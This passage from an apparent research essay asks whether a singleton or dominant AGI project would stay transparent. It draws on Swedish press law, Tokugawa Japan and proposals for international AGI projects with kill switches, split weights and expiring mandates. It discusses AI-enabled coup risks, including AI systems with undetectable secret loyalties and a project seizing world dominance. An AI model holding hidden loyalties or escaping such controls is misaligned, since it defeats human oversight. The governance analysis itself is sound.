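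These are still associations, and the risk of collapse could be causing the openness. *Transparency and Stability* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2022) reanalysed the team's own model and found that more transparency makes a revolution more likely when the risk of one is low, but less likely when it is high. A secure autocrat should therefore hide information, while one who is probably about to fall should release it and hope the news is good. If autocrats behave this way, open autocracies will collapse more often even if openness never causes a collapse.

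Either explanation gives a secure autocrat a reason to stay closed. If openness also helps democracies survive, countries could settle into two stable combinations, open democracy and closed autocracy, much as the governments in the tipping-point model do. The index fits this picture in one respect, since scores vary much more between countries than over time. But lasting differences in wealth or in the quality of statistical offices could also produce that pattern, and 35 years is too short to show whether a country's openness would last for centuries.

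It's also unclear how much of this would carry over to a singleton. An autocratic singleton that could defeat any uprising would have less to fear from bad statistics. Voters in a democratic one would find it harder to judge 2% growth without a neighbouring country that managed 5% to compare it with. International organizations now check the figures that governments report, and the World Bank leaves out those that fail basic standards. A singleton would be checking its own figures unless it kept its statisticians independent.

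### Sweden's press law

Sweden opened its government unusually early, closed it again and then reopened it. In December 1766, when parliament had much more power than the king, it passed a law that ended censorship of everything except religious writing. The law also gave people the right to read and print most official documents. Political pamphlets multiplied. When the opposition returned to power in 1769, it left the law in place, so openness survived at least one change of government.

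Sweden's press law didn't survive a change of regime. In August 1772, King Gustav III seized power in a nearly bloodless coup with French support. His new constitution abolished the fundamental laws that parliament had passed since 1680, so the press law lost its protection. In 1774 he issued an ordinance that still promised freedom of the press but allowed much less of it, and he tightened the rules further in the 1780s.

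Openness evidently didn't sustain itself in Sweden. The law depended on a powerful parliament, and once the king had broken parliament's power, he could rewrite the law. Free debate didn't prevent the coup and may have helped him, since pamphleteers had spent six years exposing the corruption of the parties he overthrew. In terms of the model, he changed the penalties while openness was still above the tipping point.

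Six years is a short time, though. If Armstrong is right that the first few generations are the most dangerous, the Swedish case may show only that new openness is fragile. Many more people might have been willing to defend the press law if it had lasted sixty years.

Secrecy didn't last in Sweden either. In 1809, army officers deposed Gustav's son, and the country adopted a new constitution, followed by a new press law in 1810. The reformers had an older press law to return to, so the early openness may have had an effect long after it ended. But the officers acted after Russia had overrun Finland, which then belonged to Sweden, and the king was easy to blame for losing a third of his realm. A singleton couldn't be discredited in this way, because it can't lose territory to a foreign power.

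### Isolated societies

Outside pressure keeps appearing in these examples, so it would help to look at a case without it. Armstrong considers Tokugawa Japan the most obvious one. In the 1630s, the Tokugawa shoguns, who had ruled since 1603, forbade most Japanese people to leave the country and tightened their earlier restrictions on European trade, soon limiting that trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki.

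The Tokugawa shogunate was secretive and banned printed discussion of its affairs. It still lasted for more than two centuries after closing the country, despite frequent peasant protests. While isolated, Japan could even give up useful weapons. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the geographer Jared Diamond's account of how the country almost completely suppressed the use of guns, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave the government a reason to rearm. The shogunate fell fifteen years later, in 1868.

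Japan's shogunate shows that a closed government can last for many generations without modern surveillance if foreigners leave it alone. Its rapid fall suggests that isolation had been protecting it. Both points support the worry that a secretive singleton would stay secretive. But the shoguns never had an open government, so their history can't show whether an open singleton would stay open. Japan was also less like a singleton than it looks, because regional lords governed their own domains, some of them eventually helped overthrow the shogunate, and the country never completely stopped trading with China and Korea.

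Armstrong suggests other cases, including periods of Chinese history and times when people at the heart of the Roman Empire thought nothing beyond its borders was worth worrying about. He also mentions isolated villages, where everyone can watch everyone else, much as they might under a singleton with universal surveillance. Villagers may be able to keep a headman honest for generations, but they meet him every day and could probably overpower him, and neither would be true of a world ruler.

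Armstrong thinks none of these examples fits very well and that we should trust them less than the rest of the historical record. The best test would be a large, modern democracy cut off from the world for several generations, and there has never been one.

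## What would have to be settled while the singleton is being formed?

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 met in private and agreed not to reveal their debates. They then published the text, and the states argued about it in public before ratifying it. So a secret founding can lead to a fairly open government. Openness during the founding would let outsiders see who is building a new power, and for what purpose, before it is dominant, while openness afterward would let people see what it does with its power.

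The American case worked because the delegates couldn't impose their text on anyone. People who built a singleton in secret might not need anybody's approval by the time they revealed it. They could promise to open the archives later, but others would need a reason to believe them.

### A group that refuses inspection

In the LessWrong forum post *Are you a Democrat singletonian, or a Republican singletonian?*, PhilGoetz (2009) asked whether Americans would vote to build an AI singleton. The commenter DanArmak doubted that any mainstream party could persuade the public to let machines rule humans. He thought the government or the military might try anyway in secret.

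He then described a foreign government or a startup that says it is building a singleton for the benefit of all mankind. The group won't let outsiders inspect the work closely or see its theories and technology, because it fears competition. It also turns down offers of help, since a helper might subvert its goals. Outsiders can:

1. stop the group by force
2. conquer it and use its technology to build a singleton of their own
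3. conquer it, publish everything and let anyone join the work
4. ignore it
5. defend it against attackers
6. start a rival project and try to finish first

DanArmak predicted that most governments and armies would choose one of the first two options. Racing is hard to justify if the winner takes everything and the racer could have attacked instead. Another commenter, wedrifid, thought ignoring the group made sense only for someone who expected to finish first anyway.

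Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the group's stated purpose, because a selfish group would claim the same one. They can learn a little more from its refusal to be inspected. Suppose they at first think the group equally likely to be honest or selfish, and that 60% of honest groups would refuse inspection, compared with 95% of selfish ones. After a refusal, the chance that the group is honest falls to about 39%. If it had agreed, the chance would have risen to about 89% before the inspectors looked at anything.

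That change could be enough to start a war. If outsiders value an honest group's singleton at 100, a selfish group's at 0 and the likely aftermath of an attack at 45, the group's refusal lowers the expected value of leaving it alone from 50 to 39, so they would now attack. An honest group that refused only to protect its trade secrets could therefore be bombed. Even a well-meaning group can make a fatal mistake, which outsiders can't catch if they can't see the work.

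DanArmak's prediction may be too gloomy. The Soviet Union knew about the American atomic bomb project through its spies and responded by building its own bomb. But a lead in building a singleton might settle who rules the world, which a few years of nuclear monopoly didn't.

### What could the builders show?

The builders have a real reason for secrecy, since rivals could use their disclosures to catch up. Like the argument for hiding weapon designs, this reason applies mostly to methods. Outsiders most need to know whom the AI obeys, who can change its instructions and who can switch it off, and those facts would teach a rival little about how to train an AI. Even this much disclosure carries a risk, because it reveals that the project exists. Wedrifid thought that other countries would use nuclear weapons to stop a singleton project begun by an American public vote.

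Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* summarizes recent work on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who identify three dangers: AI systems loyal to a leader instead of an institution, secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and a small group with exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A project could disclose its chain of command and its list of authorized users without revealing its methods. Secret loyalties are harder to rule out, since inspectors would probably have to examine the training itself.

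Most current proposals send this kind of information to a small number of people. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a single AGI project under direct US government control. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a pre-agreed list. The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team. Congress would give the board legal authority to stop the project from training new models or expanding a system's permissions. Staff could dissent anonymously through a surrogate.

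This would help the government control its own project, but everyone on the list of recipients works inside the government. Foreigners would learn nothing, and Americans would depend on Congress and whistleblowers for information.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that companies make disclosures to government in confidence, to the public, or both, as they let AI systems take over detailed decisions from staff. Independent examiners would check each company's account. The paper also gives a reason to doubt voluntary inspection. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. If companies that still answer to governments can limit an inspection in this way, a project close to dominance probably could too.

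*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends more openness about the models that companies use internally, including how autonomous the models are and how closely humans oversee them. This matters for a singleton because a project could become dominant using a system it had never released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that publishing such information, instead of only filing it with officials, lets journalists, researchers and civil society help hold developers to account. It might be sensible for a project to publish its goals and chain of command but show its methods only to inspectors from several countries.

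### Promising to open up later

A promise to become open after winning is hard to believe even if the people making it are sincere. Patell and Guest (2026) analyse a similar promise in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they wouldn't start a war to stop it from getting that AI. The two problems they identify also apply to promises of openness.

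The first is that power changes the incentives. Suppose a government would gain 1 unit of benefit today by breaking a promise of openness, but lose 3 through reduced trust and cooperation. It will keep the promise. Once it is dominant, it might gain 50 from secrecy and lose only 1 from reduced trust, because it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Patell and Guest point out that countries usually hold each other to their word through repeated dealings, which assumes that the others will still be able to respond.

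The second is that the government itself changes. New people take office, and those who stay may want different things once absolute power is within reach. One possible answer, from *The Transparent Society*, is that a fully transparent state could prove it wasn't plotting an attack, because foreign intelligence agencies could look for themselves. That would work for plans that already exist, but not for plans a future president hasn't thought of yet.

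Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure whether dominance is possible, or expect it to be temporary. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. For the harder case, they discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it difficult or impossible to break a promise later. To guarantee openness, the builders could give foreign inspectors permanent access to the data centres, or copy every record abroad as soon as it is created. A dominant power could still expel the inspectors and cut the cables, but it couldn't do so quietly or take back the records already copied. The builders have to put these measures in place while others can still insist on them.

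### Stopping halfway

Founders might also start to build mutual transparency and never finish. One reader of *The Transparent Society* predicted that the plan would go "exactly halfway", with the people at the top keeping their privacy. He also expected them to use that advantage against anyone who organized to remove it.

The post's author replied that he had not proposed stopping halfway. He thinks that if an attempt fails partway through, "the whole thing should be rolled back and undone completely". This is the right rule, but the people who would have to carry it out would benefit from breaking it. By then they would control the cameras and have the recordings. Even if the cameras were dismantled, officials would still remember who had attended a protest.

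The order in which the system is built could matter more than the promise to undo it. Suppose it takes two years to put the public under surveillance and another eight to open up the government, and that each year there is a 10% chance that the project stalls for good. There is then about a 46% chance that it stalls after the public is under surveillance but before the government is fully open. If the founders open the government first, a project that stalls during the second stage leaves the rulers more visible than the people they rule. Another reader made a similar point about the present, arguing that supporters of a transparent society should put much more effort into watching the powerful, since surveillance of everyone else is already common.

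A singleton that has to stop bioterrorism can't wait eight years before it watches anyone. It could begin with narrow surveillance powers that expire automatically unless the government meets each deadline for opening its own records. Someone outside the government would need to be able to enforce the expiry.

### An interim charter

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone having planned one:

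1. The project decides what goals to give its AI, so by default its governing board controls the AI and the systems that the AI goes on to build.
2. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, the project could gain an enormous lead. It might automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building a superintelligence of their own.
3. The project would then determine what happened next. It might hand power back, "but that would be the project's choice".

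Forethought thinks this is possible but not certain, depending on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether the project needs outside help. It thinks the possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project, under terms that expire. The members would later negotiate a permanent arrangement, when they had thought more about it and had AI to help them.

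The model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Forethought says the interim terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. But Intelsat is an easy case because a satellite network couldn't defeat its members' armies, so everyone still had to bargain when the interim terms ended.

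Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as changing the AI's basic goals or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

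The other founders could therefore block a major change but not pass one, since everyone except the United States has only 48% of the votes. If the United States preferred the interim terms when the deadline arrived, the others couldn't replace them, and the draft has no fallback for a missed deadline.

Forethought's main protection against the United States taking over would be to put half of the data centres outside the country and give leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the AI's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. The founders could use these controls to help enforce the deadline, by agreeing that the AI stops running unless they renew their consent.

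These devices are much better than a promise because they don't rely on the project's good will, but they may not work for long. The AI has to be unlocked somewhere to run, and whoever controls that building might copy it. A superintelligence might also help one member build new data centres without switches. Until then, the Netherlands and Japan could withhold chipmaking equipment, but afterwards the members might have nothing left to withhold.

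Member countries could check a multilateral project more easily than a single country's project, but outside countries would find it harder to check. Forethought notes that a single country's project might have to share its AI if others threatened war or cut off its supplies, and that such pressure is less likely to work against a coalition that includes the whole supply chain. Outside countries would get a share of the benefits and a commitment to respect their sovereignty, but only the members could enforce that commitment.

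Forethought defends the small coalition partly by counting the people it represents. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while extending representation to all eight billion multiplies it by only another 80. That is a good argument that a coalition is much better than a dictator, but it is less reassuring for the billions of people who would live under the project with nobody inside to monitor it for them. The draft treaty sets out votes, shares and benefits in some detail, but includes no duty to report to the public. Adding one would be much easier before the project starts than after it has won.

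### Powers that expire

In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill recommends temporary commitments more generally, with any major new law or institution ending after a fixed period unless people reauthorized it. Thomas Jefferson similarly wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years, and called enforcing one for longer "an act of force and not of right". MacAskill adds that a law could expire after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work, rather than after a set number of years. This would bring the review forward if AI caused decades of change in a single year.

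Expiry dates can also weaken openness. If a charter's disclosure rules expire at the same time as the powers it grants, a ruler who dislikes the rules only has to block the renewal of those rules. Founders should make the powers temporary but keep the duty to disclose in force until somebody repeals it.

In an ordinary state, an expired law loses its force because judges, police officers and taxpayers stop acting on it. An automated singleton might not need any of them, so its founders would have to train its AI systems to refuse orders from a government whose mandate had run out, and let outsiders verify the training before the systems took over. An expiry date on the government's mandate may therefore be credible only if outsiders could inspect how the singleton was founded.

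### A world body without sovereignty

All these arrangements are hard to enforce because the new power no longer needs anyone else. The commenter on Armstrong's essay who cited the medieval Church as a precedent wanted to avoid creating such a power. In the commenter's proposal, countries would keep their governments and armies, and the world body's only role would be to make certain dangerous activities, such as research on lethal microbes, visible to everyone.

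The commenter imagined two groups in each country, one that cares about existential risk and one that doesn't. Humanity could survive if the careful group controlled the other in every country. But if ten countries can do the research and the careful group has a 95% chance of staying in control in each, its chance of staying in control in all ten is only about 60%, assuming the countries are independent. Global visibility provides a second line of defence, because when the careful group loses control somewhere, other countries find out and help to stop the research.

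The other members would enforce the terms with their own forces and money. They could also keep the world body open by refusing to fund it if it hid what its inspectors were doing. The commenter thought this would work better with many powers than with two, which makes sense, because with two the only country able to punish a cheat is its rival. The arrangement might fail against a member stronger than all the others together, and the commenter wasn't sure it could restrain countries at war, though nuclear powers have fought wars without using nuclear weapons. A body that its members could abolish doesn't really meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

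*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something similar for AI. Countries would begin with limited declarations about their AI work, then set up disclosure between pairs as a template for others, accept verified limits, and finally turn these into a formal agreement. If this process stopped halfway, governments would know more about each other's projects, and none would have gained power over the rest. Their citizens might know no more than before, because governments can exchange such reports without publishing them.
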